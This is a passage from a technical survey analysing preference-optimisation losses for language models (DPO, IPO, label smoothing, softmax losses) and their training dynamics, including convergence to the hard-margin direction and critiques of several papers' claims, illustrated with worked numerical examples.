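In the two-response example with unanimous annotators, IPO gives the preferred response a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$, 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 51% at $\tau = 10$. DPO would push the probability towards 100% at all three values of $\tau$.

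Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with three or four responses. In one problem, the labels ranked three responses consistently, and the policy had one parameter per response. After 18,000 steps, DPO had given the top response essentially all the probability at every $\tau$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when $\tau$ was large.

A second test is less convincing. Of four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time. They report that at $\tau = 0.1$ IPO favours the fourth response and DPO favours the first, which they attribute to the 99% win rate. But if all pairs are equally common, DPO's population optimum also favours the fourth. At that optimum, each response's predicted win rates must have the same sum as its true ones, so the response with the highest total win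 rate, here the fourth, has the highest reward. DPO's reported choice must then come from the sampling or the optimisation.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, criticise how IPO handles consistent labels. If the data contain A over B and B over C, IPO sets both log-ratio differences to $1/(2\tau)$, so the difference between A and C is $1/\tau$. Adding the label A over C should strengthen the case for A, but it shrinks that difference to $2/(3\tau)$. The smaller value is correct under IPO's objective. Against a uniformly chosen response, counting a response against itself as half a win, A wins 5/6 of the time and C wins 1/6. The two-label dataset gives a larger value because it lacks the comparison between A and C, which IPO's derivation assumes is present.

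A finite target also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio of two probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. IPO therefore needs coverage, just as DPO does. The proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that IPO's optimum is unique requires $\mu$ to cover every response the reference policy can produce.

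### Label smoothing

A simpler way to keep the optimum finite is to pretend that some labels are wrong. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, treats each label as having a probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed:

$$L_\varepsilon(m) = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) compares the label-smoothed loss with other DPO variants. The loss has derivative $\sigma(m)-(1-\varepsilon)$ in the margin $m$, so a single label has the same effect as a group of annotators in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ disagree with it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss is smallest at a margin of 2.20.

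The table gives the margin that minimises each loss on one pair, for different proportions of annotators who prefer the first response. For IPO the margin is $\tau h$.

| Annotators preferring the first response | DPO | DPO with 10% label smoothing | IPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 2.20 | 0.50 |

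For unanimous labels, IPO has the same optimum as label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.38$, so by this measure it restricts the margin much more than the 10% smoothing in the table. When the margin overshoots the optimum, the gradient pulling it back grows in proportion to the overshoot under IPO but levels off under label smoothing.

Both remedies also shrink margins on pairs where annotators disagree, even though DPO already has a finite optimum there. When 75% of annotators prefer a response, for example, IPO's margin of 0.25 would imply a preference of only 56% under Bradley-Terry. This is not an error in IPO, which does not assume Bradley-Terry, but it means that applying the logistic function to IPO's margins does not recover the preference probabilities.

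### The degenerate policies that DPO permits

An infinite margin requires the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the dispreferred response's to become infinite, but the preferred response can still be very unlikely. Fisch and colleagues consider a policy with a separate parameter for each response and a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. In this setting, the DPO loss approaches its lower limit whenever the probabilities of all dispreferred responses go to zero and those of the preferred responses stay positive. The preferred responses' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses that are absent from the data.

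Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the dispreferred one 0.4, and let $\beta$ be 0.1. A sensible policy might raise the preferred response to 0.6 and lower the other to $10^{-6}$, for a margin of 1.40 and a loss of 0.22. Another policy might give the preferred response a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the dispreferred one $10^{-60}$, and almost always produce something else. Its margin is 12.5 and its loss is 0.000004.

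This setting is a simplification because real networks share parameters between responses. Fisch and colleagues argue that it is closer to practice than it looks, because most pairs have one or a few labels and a language model can have billions of parameters. Yang and colleagues exclude this situation when they use the difference between two policies' losses to bound the distance between them. Their bound assumes "non-degenerate preferences", for which the loss keeps some curvature at the optimum, whereas at an infinite margin the curvature is zero.

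Such solutions exist, but training may not find them, so Fisch and colleagues also analyse gradient descent for a policy that picks each word independently of the others. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, $a$, $b$ and $c$, which are equally likely at first, and the preferred response is $ab$ and the dispreferred response $ac$. Both responses contain $a$, so training leaves its score unchanged while raising the score of $b$ and lowering that of $c$. The probability of $ab$ rises from 11% to a peak of 16.5%, then falls towards zero as the probability of $bb$ approaches one. The initial rise is consistent with their theorem, which covers only an upper bound on the preferred response's probability. That bound falls from the start.

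Their remedy reintroduces a reward model, which they fit to the labels. They then use a squared loss to train the policy so that its implicit reward differences match the reward model's. These targets are finite as long as the reward model's outputs are. They tested the method on pairs of Reddit summaries, all relabelled by a separate reward model standing in for the annotators. They selected training sets in which a chosen proportion of the labels favoured the longer summary. When that proportion was half or less, the methods with a fitted reward model beat both DPO and IPO. On a dialogue dataset without this manipulation, the gain was small. The best version's responses beat the starting model's 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

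These results are stronger evidence for using a reward model than for the claim that unlimited margins are the problem. IPO also has finite targets and still did worse, as did a version of DPO with an extra KL penalty. The fitted reward model must therefore contribute something besides a limit on the margin.

### What sets the margin in practice

Fisch and colleagues note that $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change the destination. On separable data, the margin at the end of a run therefore depends on how far training has gone. To see how, consider one pair and plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, and assume that the squared length $J^2$ of the gradient of the log-probability gap stays constant. A step changes the gap by $\eta\beta J^2\sigma(-m)$ and the margin by $\beta$ times that. Treating the steps as continuous and starting from a margin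 of zero, the margin after $n$ steps satisfies

$$m + e^m = 1 + \eta\,\beta^2 J^2 n.$$

The margin is 2.2 when $\eta\beta^2J^2n$ is 10, 4.6 when it is 100, and 6.9 when it is 1,000. Once this product is large, training ten times as long or using ten times the learning rate adds only about 2.3 to the margin. The margin diverges so slowly that an ordinary run can end with a modest one even though the loss has no minimum.

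With the learning rate and the number of steps fixed, lowering an already small $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, contrary to the usual view that a lower $\beta$ lets it move further away. The log-ratio difference $m/\beta$ is roughly $\eta\beta J^2n/2$ when $\beta$ is small, so it rises with $\beta$. It peaks at the $\beta$ for which the margin reaches exactly 2, then falls as $\beta$ increases further.

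Kruzhilov studied this effect in August 2026 and separates two roles of $\beta$. It sets the preference scale, meaning how large a log-ratio difference corresponds to a given preference probability. It also multiplies the gradient, so under plain gradient descent it acts as part of the learning rate. His model assumes that training effectively stops once the derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ falls below some threshold $g$. Setting $\beta\sigma(-\beta h) = g$ gives

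$$h = \frac1\beta\log\left(\frac{\beta}{g}-1\right), \qquad \beta > 2g.$$

If $\beta$ is at most $2g$, the gradient starts below the threshold and the policy does not move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above it, $h$ rises to a peak at $\beta \approx 4.6g$ and then declines.

To test the model, he trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent and five random seeds. At the lowest values of $\beta$ the policy barely moved. The final KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. The initial gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%, as the formula requires.

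The numbers are consistent with the model. Kruzhilov estimates $g$ at about 0.0006 from the position of the peak, which puts the edge of the dead zone at 0.0012. The model then predicts a log-ratio difference 1.54 times as large at $\beta = 0.002$ as at $\beta = 0.01$, which matches the ratio of the two KL values. This close agreement is partly luck, because KL need not be proportional to the log-ratio difference. The peak's location does not test the model, because it was used to estimate $g$ and because the constant-gradient model above also produces a peak, without any threshold.

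Kruzhilov also shows that policies with nearly the same loss can differ greatly. Two runs on UltraFeedback had nearly identical validation losses. One used $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate. Their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chatbot responses, differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov attributes the matching losses to the equal products $\eta\beta$. This explanation is only approximate, because in the constant-gradient model the margins coincide when $\eta\beta^2$ is equal. When $\eta\beta$ is equal and $\beta$ differs by a factor of two, the margins end up about 0.69 apart.

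The dead zone matters less with Adam-family optimisers, which most language-model training uses. Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels a constant factor such as $\beta$ unless the gradients are tiny. Kruzhilov estimates that, at the start of an UltraFeedback run, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.00000065 to halve Adam's updates, far below the typical range of 0.01 to 0.2.

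He proposes dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$, which removes the extra factor from the gradient, and subtracting a constant. For any positive $\beta$, this doesn't change how the loss ranks policies, so the new loss also has no finite minimiser on separable data. In the form of IPO that Kruzhilov analyses, a smaller coefficient makes the first update larger, the opposite of DPO. The version Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues print has an additional factor of $\tau$, which makes the initial derivative −1 for every $\tau$.

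As $\beta$ approaches zero, Kruzhilov's rescaled loss becomes $-h/2$. Minimising it maximises the average log-ratio difference, without giving less weight to pairs that the policy already gets right. In this limit, DPO is exactly average-margin maximisation, apart from the factor $\beta$ in the margin. Kruzhilov found training at $\beta = 0$ less stable than at any positive value he tried.

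## Gradient descent and the hard-margin direction

When $\beta$ is positive, the pairs' weights and the update direction change during training. On separable data with margins that are linear in the parameters, the update direction converges to the hard-margin direction, which maximises the worst-case margin. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues gives the details.

### The limit on separable data

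Let each pair $i$ have a fixed vector $z_i$ and a margin $w \cdot z_i$, where $w$ is the parameter vector. Gradient descent minimises the sum of $-\log\sigma(w \cdot z_i)$ over the pairs, with a constant and sufficiently small learning rate. If the data are separable, then from any starting point the parameters after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w \cdot z_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

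The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The length of $w(t)$ therefore goes to infinity, while its direction converges to that of $\hat w$.

The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Rescaled to length 1, it has the largest worst-case margin of any vector of that length. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that solves the same problem to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap.

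Since the loss has no finite minimiser on separable data, gradient descent sends every margin to infinity. Each step moves $w$ in the direction $\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\, z_i$, where $m_i$ is the margin of pair $i$.

The limiting direction follows from the weights on the pairs. At a large margin, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so a pair with a margin of 5 has about 7 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 7. Doubling the length of the parameter vector raises the margins to 10 and 14 and the ratio to about 55, and tripling it raises the ratio to about 400. Late gradients therefore come almost entirely from the pairs with the smallest margins, called support vectors or, here, support pairs. These gradients dominate the total change in the parameters, so the limiting direction must be a combination of the support pairs' vectors with non-negative coefficients. Because all other pairs have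 larger margins, this direction satisfies the optimality condition of the hard-margin problem, which has a single solution. The full proof also has to show that the direction converges.

Gradient descent converges slowly to the hard-margin direction. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but for almost every dataset the distance to that direction falls only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Halving this distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

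The theorem covers any smooth, decreasing loss whose slope has an exponential tail. It does not apply to IPO or to DPO with label smoothing, because those losses have finite optima. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not converge to the hard-margin direction.

### A growing bound on the parameter norm

A similar result holds without gradient descent. If one minimises the loss exactly over all parameter vectors of length at most $B$, the direction of the minimiser converges to the hard-margin direction as $B$ grows. Rosset and colleagues proved this in 2004 in an equivalent form, which replaces the bound with a penalty on the length and lets the penalty shrink to zero.

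The proof is short and shows how large the margins have to be. Let $\gamma^*$ be the largest worst-case margin that a vector of length 1 can achieve, and let $n$ be the number of pairs. At length $B$, the hard-margin direction gives every pair a margin of at least $B\gamma^*$, so its total loss is at most $n e^{-B\gamma^*}$. A vector whose smallest margin is $m_{\min} \ge 0$ has a loss of at least $e^{-m_{\min}} \ln 2$ from that pair alone. The minimiser cannot have a higher loss than the hard-margin direction, so once $B$ is large enough to rule out negative margins,

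$$m_{\min} \ge B\gamma^* - \ln n - 0.37.$$

The minimiser's worst-case margin is thus within $\ln n + 0.37$ of the best possible one, $B\gamma^*$. This bound on the shortfall is 7.3 for 1,000 pairs and 11.4 for 60,000. As $B$ grows, the shortfall becomes negligible relative to $B\gamma^*$. However, the guarantee is weak until $B\gamma^*$ is well above these values, and a pair with a margin of 7.3 already has a gradient weight below 0.001.

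### Log-linear DPO as logistic regression

The theorem applies to DPO without approximation if the policy is log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y')}},$$

where $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of features. The denominator is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the log-probability gap. This leaves $\theta \cdot \delta$, where $\delta = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ is the feature difference. The DPO margin is then

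$$m = \beta\,\theta \cdot \delta - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) use this form to treat DPO as logistic regression on feature differences, where the reference policy adds a fixed offset for each pair. If the reference policy is log-linear in the same features, with parameters $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the offset disappears and the margin is $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) \cdot \delta$.

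Another way to remove the offset works for any reference policy. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, write the policy as the reference policy multiplied by $e^{v \cdot \phi(x,y)}$ and rescaled to sum to one, where $\phi$ is again a fixed feature vector. The reference probabilities then cancel, so the margin is exactly $\beta\, v \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is now a difference in $\phi$. Training starts at $v = 0$, where the policy equals the reference policy.

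In both cases, setting $z_i = \beta\delta_i$ turns DPO into the problem that Soudry and colleagues solved. If the pairs are separable, gradient descent converges to the hard-margin direction. $\beta$ does not affect this direction because it scales every feature difference equally.

### A two-pair example

Suppose pair A has a feature difference of (1, 0), pair B has one of (0, 2), and $\beta$ is 1. A parameter change of $(a, b)$ gives A a margin of $a$ and B a margin of $2b$.

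Both pairs start with a weight of 0.5, so the first step follows the sum of the two differences, (1, 2). This direction maximises the average margin, $(a + 2b)/2$. Scaled to length 1, it gives A a margin of 0.447 and B 1.789.

The hard-margin direction maximises the smaller of $a$ and $2b$ for a change of fixed length. The maximum is at $a = 2b$, which gives the direction (1, 0.5). Scaled to length 1, this direction gives both pairs a margin of 0.894.

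Training moves gradually from (1, 2) to (1, 0.5). Since each pair depends on a different parameter, the constant-gradient formula from the previous section applies to each separately. If $\tau$ is the learning rate times the number of steps, the margins satisfy

$$m_A + e^{m_A} = 1 + \tau, \qquad m_B + e^{m_B} = 1 + 4\tau.$$

The table gives the solution at several values of $\tau$, with the margins divided by the length of the parameter change.

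| $\tau$ | Parameter change $(a, b)$ | $b/a$ | Normalised margin of A | Normalised margin of B | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First step | – | 2.00 | 0.447 | 1.789 | 1.118 |
| 1 | (0.44, 0.65) | 1.48 | 0.561 | 1.655 | 1.108 |
| 10 | (2.18, 1.81) | 0.83 | 0.769 | 1.279 | 1.024 |
| 100 | (4.57, 2.99) | 0.65 | 0.837 | 1.095 | 0.966 |
| 1,000 | (6.90, 4.15) | 0.60 | 0.857 | 1.030 | 0.944 |
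| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 7.60) | 0.55 | 0.876 | 0.964 | 0.920 |
| Limit | – | 0.50 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.894 |

Relative to the length of the parameter change, the worst-case margin rises throughout and the average margin falls. The average margin itself still rises because both pairs' margins keep growing.

For large $\tau$, the ratio $b/a$ is approximately $0.5 + 0.69/\log\tau$, so it approaches 0.5 at a logarithmic rate. Most of the turn happens early, while the margins grow from near zero to about 4, and the rest is extremely slow. A smaller $\beta$ slows the whole process because $\beta^2\tau$ replaces $\tau$ in the two equations. At $\beta = 0.1$, training needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same point as at $\beta = 1$.

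Repeating a pair does not change the limit. With 1,000 copies of A and one of B, the first step follows (1000, 2), almost entirely along A, but the hard-margin direction is still (1, 0.5). Convergence is even slower, with $b/a$ at 0.30 when $\tau$ is 1,000. In the misspecified case described earlier, by contrast, annotators disagree and the number of comparisons of each kind determines the optimum.

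Nika and colleagues derive a much faster rate for log-linear DPO. Their upper bound on the squared distance to the optimum shrinks as $(1 - \beta/n)^t$, up to constants. The two rates are compatible because they project the parameters back into a ball of fixed radius $B$ after every gradient step. The loss has a minimiser in this ball even on separable data, and training converges to it. The constants in the bound depend exponentially on $\beta B$, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the ball grows. This agrees with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, which implies that the parameters need a number of steps exponential in $B$ to reach length $B$.

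The printed proof has a gap, because it assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is at least the sum of their squared lengths. This fails when the gradients from different pairs point in opposite directions, as they do when annotators disagree. Exponential convergence still holds if the parameters start at zero, because inside the ball the curvature of the logistic loss stays above a positive constant along every direction in which the feature differences vary. The rate then depends on how much the feature differences vary.

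### From log-linear policies to neural networks

A language model normalises each token's probability separately, given the tokens before it. Once two responses diverge, their normalisers differ and no longer cancel, so the margin is not linear in the network's parameters. Sasaki and Sato deal with this by linearising the margin around the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$m_i(\theta) \approx b_i + \Phi_i \cdot (\theta - \theta_0), \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

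Here $b_i$ is the initial margin of pair $i$, and the gradient vector $\Phi_i$ replaces the feature difference. This approximation is known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Their lemma applies the theorem of Soudry and colleagues to the linearised margins, using gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The lemma as printed defines the limiting direction as the solution of

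$$\max_{\|u\| \le 1}\ \min_i\ \{u \cdot \Phi_i + b_i\}.$$

The printed formula should not include the offsets $b_i$. The parameter change grows without bound, so a fixed offset becomes negligible next to $\Phi_i \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$. If pair B in the example starts with a margin of 1, the printed formula maximises the smaller of $a$ and $2b + 1$, which gives the direction (1, 0). Gradient descent still converges in direction to (1, 0.5), since $m_B = 2b + 1$ still grows like $\log 4\tau$. At large margins, an offset of $b_i$ multiplies a pair's loss by $e^{-b_i}$, which has the same effect as changing the number of copies of the pair.

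As printed, the separability assumption also includes the offsets, which makes it too weak. For example, with one parameter and margins of $\theta + 2$ and $-\theta + 2$, both margins are positive at $\theta = 0$, so the assumption holds. But the loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and the parameter never diverges.

Neither problem affects DPO runs that start from the reference policy, because every offset is then zero. Sasaki and Sato point this out and use zero offsets in the rest of their analysis. For other starting points, the lemma holds once the offsets are removed from both the assumption and the formula.

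Soudry and colleagues consider a classifier whose intercept is learned as one more parameter. The intercept then counts towards the length of the parameter vector, and the limit differs from that of a standard SVM. The reference policy's contribution to the DPO margin is fixed rather than learned, so it does not affect the limit.

### Counting the support pairs

Sasaki and Sato want to explain why DPO changes relatively few of a model's parameters, and part of their answer is that few pairs determine the limiting direction. They bound the number of support pairs by

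$$|\mathrm{SV}| \le \min\left\{n,\ \frac{\lambda_{\max}(K)}{\gamma^{*2}}\right\},$$

where $K$ is the matrix of dot products between the vectors $\Phi_i$, $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is its largest eigenvalue and $\gamma^*$ is the best worst-case margin for a parameter change of length 1. For 100 pairs they report ratios of 14.58 for GPT-2 Small and 11.33 for GPT-2 Medium, two early language models with 124 and 355 million parameters. They conclude that at most 14 and 11 pairs, respectively, are support pairs.

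The inequality is correct but uninformative, because its upper bound on the number of support pairs, $\lambda_{\max}(K)/\gamma^{*2}$, is always at least the total number of pairs, $n$. If $u^*$ is the hard-margin direction, then $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is at least $\sum_i (u^* \cdot \Phi_i)^2$, and each of the $n$ terms in this sum is at least $\gamma^{*2}$. In the two-pair example, the bound is $4/0.8 = 5$.

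The reported ratios of 14 and 11 therefore conflict with the paper's definitions, which require both to be at least 100. The paper uses the margin reached during training in place of $\gamma^*$, but this can only raise the ratio. The calculation must contain an error or an unstated normalisation, so the reported ratios are not evidence that there are few support pairs.

There may be many support pairs. If the vectors $\Phi_i$ are at right angles to one another, every pair is a support pair, as in the example. A network with hundreds of millions of parameters has more than enough dimensions for 100 such vectors, although gradients from similar text usually overlap.

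The other part of their explanation is that the vectors $\Phi_i$ are themselves sparse, because tokens shared by the two responses contribute similar gradients, which cancel. In five models, more than 90% of the entries of a representative vector were close to zero, compared with 4–20% for ordinary fine-tuning on preferred responses. This is a direct measurement and does not depend on the hard-margin result. But it is weak evidence that the combined update is sparse, because about 8.7% of the entries for GPT-2 Small were not near zero, so even 14 support pairs could together change every parameter.

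### How the gradient weight concentrates

Sasaki and Sato also measured how unevenly pairs contribute during training. Under the linearised model, the parameter change after training for a time $T$ is

$$\theta(T) - \theta_0 = \sum_i A_i(T)\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i(T) = \int_0^T \sigma(-m_i)\,dt.$$

The cumulative weight $A_i$ is the total weight that pair $i$ has received. If all 1,000 pairs in the measurement contributed equally, the top 10% would hold 10% of the total.

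| Model and dataset | After first epoch | Intermediate | End of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small, Helpful and Harmless | 10.9% | 28.8% (100 epochs) | 39.6% (1,000 epochs) |
| GPT-2 Medium, Helpful and Harmless | 11.0% | 32.3% (100 epochs) | 43.7% (1,000 epochs) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.8% | 41.8% (2 epochs) | 52.5% (3 epochs) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 11.2% | 39.9% (2 epochs) | 43.8% (3 epochs) |

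After one epoch, the pairs still have nearly uniform weights, so the update up to that point is close to plain gradient ascent on the average margin. But by the third epoch on the larger models, a tenth of the pairs have received about half of the total weight.

Cumulative weight can concentrate on a small share of the data even when no hard-margin direction exists, so this concentration does not show that training has converged to that direction. Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses and nine agree. This data is not separable, and the parameters stay finite. At the optimum, each majority label has a weight of 0.1 and the minority label has a weight of 0.9. Over a long training run, the minority label, which is 10% of the data, therefore receives 50% of the cumulative weight.

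The concentration of weight also does not identify the support pairs. In the two-pair example, A and B are both support pairs, but A ends up with 80% of the cumulative weight because B's feature difference is longer.

The shares were also still changing. GPT-2 Small's share rose by 11 percentage points between 100 and 1,000 epochs, and Llama's rose by the same amount in the last epoch alone. The paper does not state the optimiser, learning rate or $\beta$, so comparing the runs by number of epochs is not very informative.

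A more direct test would compare the parameter change with the hard-margin direction. For neural networks in general, *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) proposes tracking the normalised margins and the alignment with the SVM solution after the model has fitted its training data. This would be feasible for 100 pairs, since the SVM solution can be computed from $K$, which is only a 100-by-100 matrix. Sasaki and Sato calculated $K$ for their bound but did not report the alignment.

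### Does the limit describe real training?

The linearised model is accurate when the parameters stay close to their starting values, but the theorem describes what happens as they move infinitely far away. A very wide network can reach sizeable margins with small parameter changes, and it may follow the linearised path for a while. However, the limit in the theorem is a property of the linearised model. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

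Some results do not require linearisation. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) summarises work on homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Researchers have proved that the direction of these networks' parameters converges to one that satisfies the optimality conditions for maximising the margin. Since the problem is no longer convex, a direction that satisfies these conditions need not give the largest possible worst-case margin. Transformers are generally not homogeneous, and neither is the DPO margin, because of the per-token normalisers.

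A more basic obstacle is that preference training usually lasts only a few epochs. Soudry and colleagues illustrated their theory by training an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. The norm of its last layer grew from 13.6 after 50 epochs to 27.5 at the end, when it was still growing slowly. If most margins are still well below 1 when preference training stops, the gradient weights are all close to 0.5, and the average-margin direction describes the run better than the hard-margin direction does.

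Cai and colleagues analyse this early phase. They ask which dispreferred responses most improve a model, and derive a bound for a limited number of steps. The bound's leading term depends on the average feature difference, so in that term, mixing two sources of dispreferred responses gives a weighted average of their effects. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter coding model by replacing dispreferred responses from a model of the same size with ones from a 1-billion-parameter model. As the small model's share went from 0% to 100%, the success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3%. This is consistent with an effect of proportions, which would matter less in the hard-margin limit. However, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two regimes, because changing the share also changes which pairs are in the data.

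Noisy labels can make the data inseparable, in which case some parameters may diverge while others converge. Suppose one pair has a feature difference of (1, 0), and four labels on another comparison give differences of (0, 1) three times and (0, −1) once. At $\beta = 1$, the first parameter grows without bound while the second converges to ln 3. The parameter direction therefore converges to (1, 0), and the minority label's margin converges to about −1.1. Ji and Telgarsky proved a general version of this result, which *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists among several extensions of the original theorem.

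In a large network, the data can be separable despite label noise. If the vectors $\Phi_i$ are linearly independent, some parameter change gives every pair a margin of exactly 1, whatever the labels are. This is possible whenever there are more parameters than pairs, unless the dataset contains the same comparison with opposite labels. Gradient descent would then eventually fit the wrong labels too. Mislabelled pairs are likely to be among the hardest to fit, and therefore among the support pairs.

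### The choice of optimiser

The hard-margin direction depends on how we measure the size of a parameter change. Gradient descent, with or without mini-batches or momentum, converges to the direction with the largest worst-case margin for a given Euclidean length. Adam rescales each parameter's update separately, which can change the limiting direction.

Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, compare several versions of Adam. When Adam uses the whole dataset at every step, it tends towards the largest worst-case margin achievable with the same limit on the change in each parameter. In the two-pair example, Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1), and continuing in that direction is optimal by this measure. The Euclidean normalised margins in that direction are 0.707 and 1.414, so the worst-case margin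 is lower than the 0.894 that gradient descent approaches. Adam's first step also differs from the average-margin direction (1, 2).

With one example per step, the direction Adam converges to depends on the data. Baek and colleagues prove that it converges to the Euclidean hard-margin direction when all entries of each data vector have the same absolute value. They confirm this on a dataset of four vectors with four entries each, on which full-batch Adam converges to a different direction. For other datasets, they characterise the limit using a simplified version of Adam, which maximises the margin under a norm that depends on the data.

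Practical implementations of Adam also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If training continued indefinitely, the gradients would shrink below this constant, Adam would start to behave like gradient descent, and the weights would converge to the Euclidean hard-margin direction. A short preference run is unlikely to get that far. Kruzhilov's estimate for UltraFeedback implies that gradients at the start of training are far too large for the constant to matter.

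## Softmax losses over several responses and the hardest rejected response

The results so far concern pairs of responses, but many datasets contain several responses to each prompt. UltraFeedback, for example, has four, each scored by GPT-4. Developers can split such data into pairs and use DPO, or they can use a loss that compares all the responses at once. Some of these losses depend mainly on the hardest-response margin, which is the reward of the preferred response minus the highest reward among the rejected responses.

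### From rankings to a softmax loss

The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. It treats a ranking of $n$ responses as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all $n$, then the best of the remaining $n-1$, and so on. At every stage, the probability of picking a response is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Writing $r_{(j)}$ for the reward of the response in position $j$, the probability of the whole ranking is

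$$p\big(y_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ y_{(n)}\big) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r_{(j)}}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n} e^{r_{(k)}}}.$$

The Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of this product, with DPO's implicit rewards in place of the true ones. For two responses, it is the DPO loss.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derive a simpler loss for data that identify only the best response. They add up the probabilities of all rankings that put this response first. The later choices sum to one, which leaves only the first factor. Let $r_w$ be the reward of the preferred response, $r_j$ the rewards of the $n-1$ others, and $m_j = r_w - r_j$. The softmax loss is then

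$$L = -\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + \sum_j e^{r_j}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

The later ranking choices, which the softmax loss leaves out, have a large effect early in training. Suppose that all $n$ responses start with an implicit reward of zero and that these rewards can move independently. A small gradient step on the Plackett-Luce loss then widens the margin between the best and second-best responses by only $1/(n-1)$ as much as the same step on the softmax loss, because the term for the second choice raises the second-best response's reward almost as strongly as the term for the first choice raises the best response's. With 100 responses, the softmax loss widens this margin 99 times as fast. This supports Zou and colleagues' objection that the Plackett-Luce loss encourages a harmful response for being better than a more harmful one.

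They also object that the softmax loss treats all dispreferred responses equally. This is true of the formula but not of its gradient, which is

$$\nabla L = -(1-p_w)\Big(\nabla r_w - \sum_j \omega_j \nabla r_j\Big), \qquad \omega_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}},$$

where $p_w$ is the predicted probability that the preferred response comes first. As Chen, Tan and colleagues point out, the weight $\omega_j$ is largest for the dispreferred responses that currently have the highest implicit rewards. If two rivals have rewards of 1.9 and −10, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The softmax loss therefore already concentrates on hard rivals, judged by the policy's own implicit rewards.

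### How close the softmax loss is to a margin loss

Let $m$ be the hardest-response margin, the smallest of the $m_j$. The sum inside the logarithm has $n$ terms, including the 1, and the largest of them is $e^{\max(0,-m)}$. The sum is at least this term and at most $n$ times it, so

$$\max(0,-m) \;\le\; L \;\le\; \max(0,-m) + \log n.$$

The log-sum-exp bound keeps the softmax loss within $\log n$ of $\max(0,-m)$, a margin loss that is zero when the preferred response has the highest reward and otherwise equals the shortfall. If the rewards are large compared with $\log n$, the relative difference between the two losses is small.

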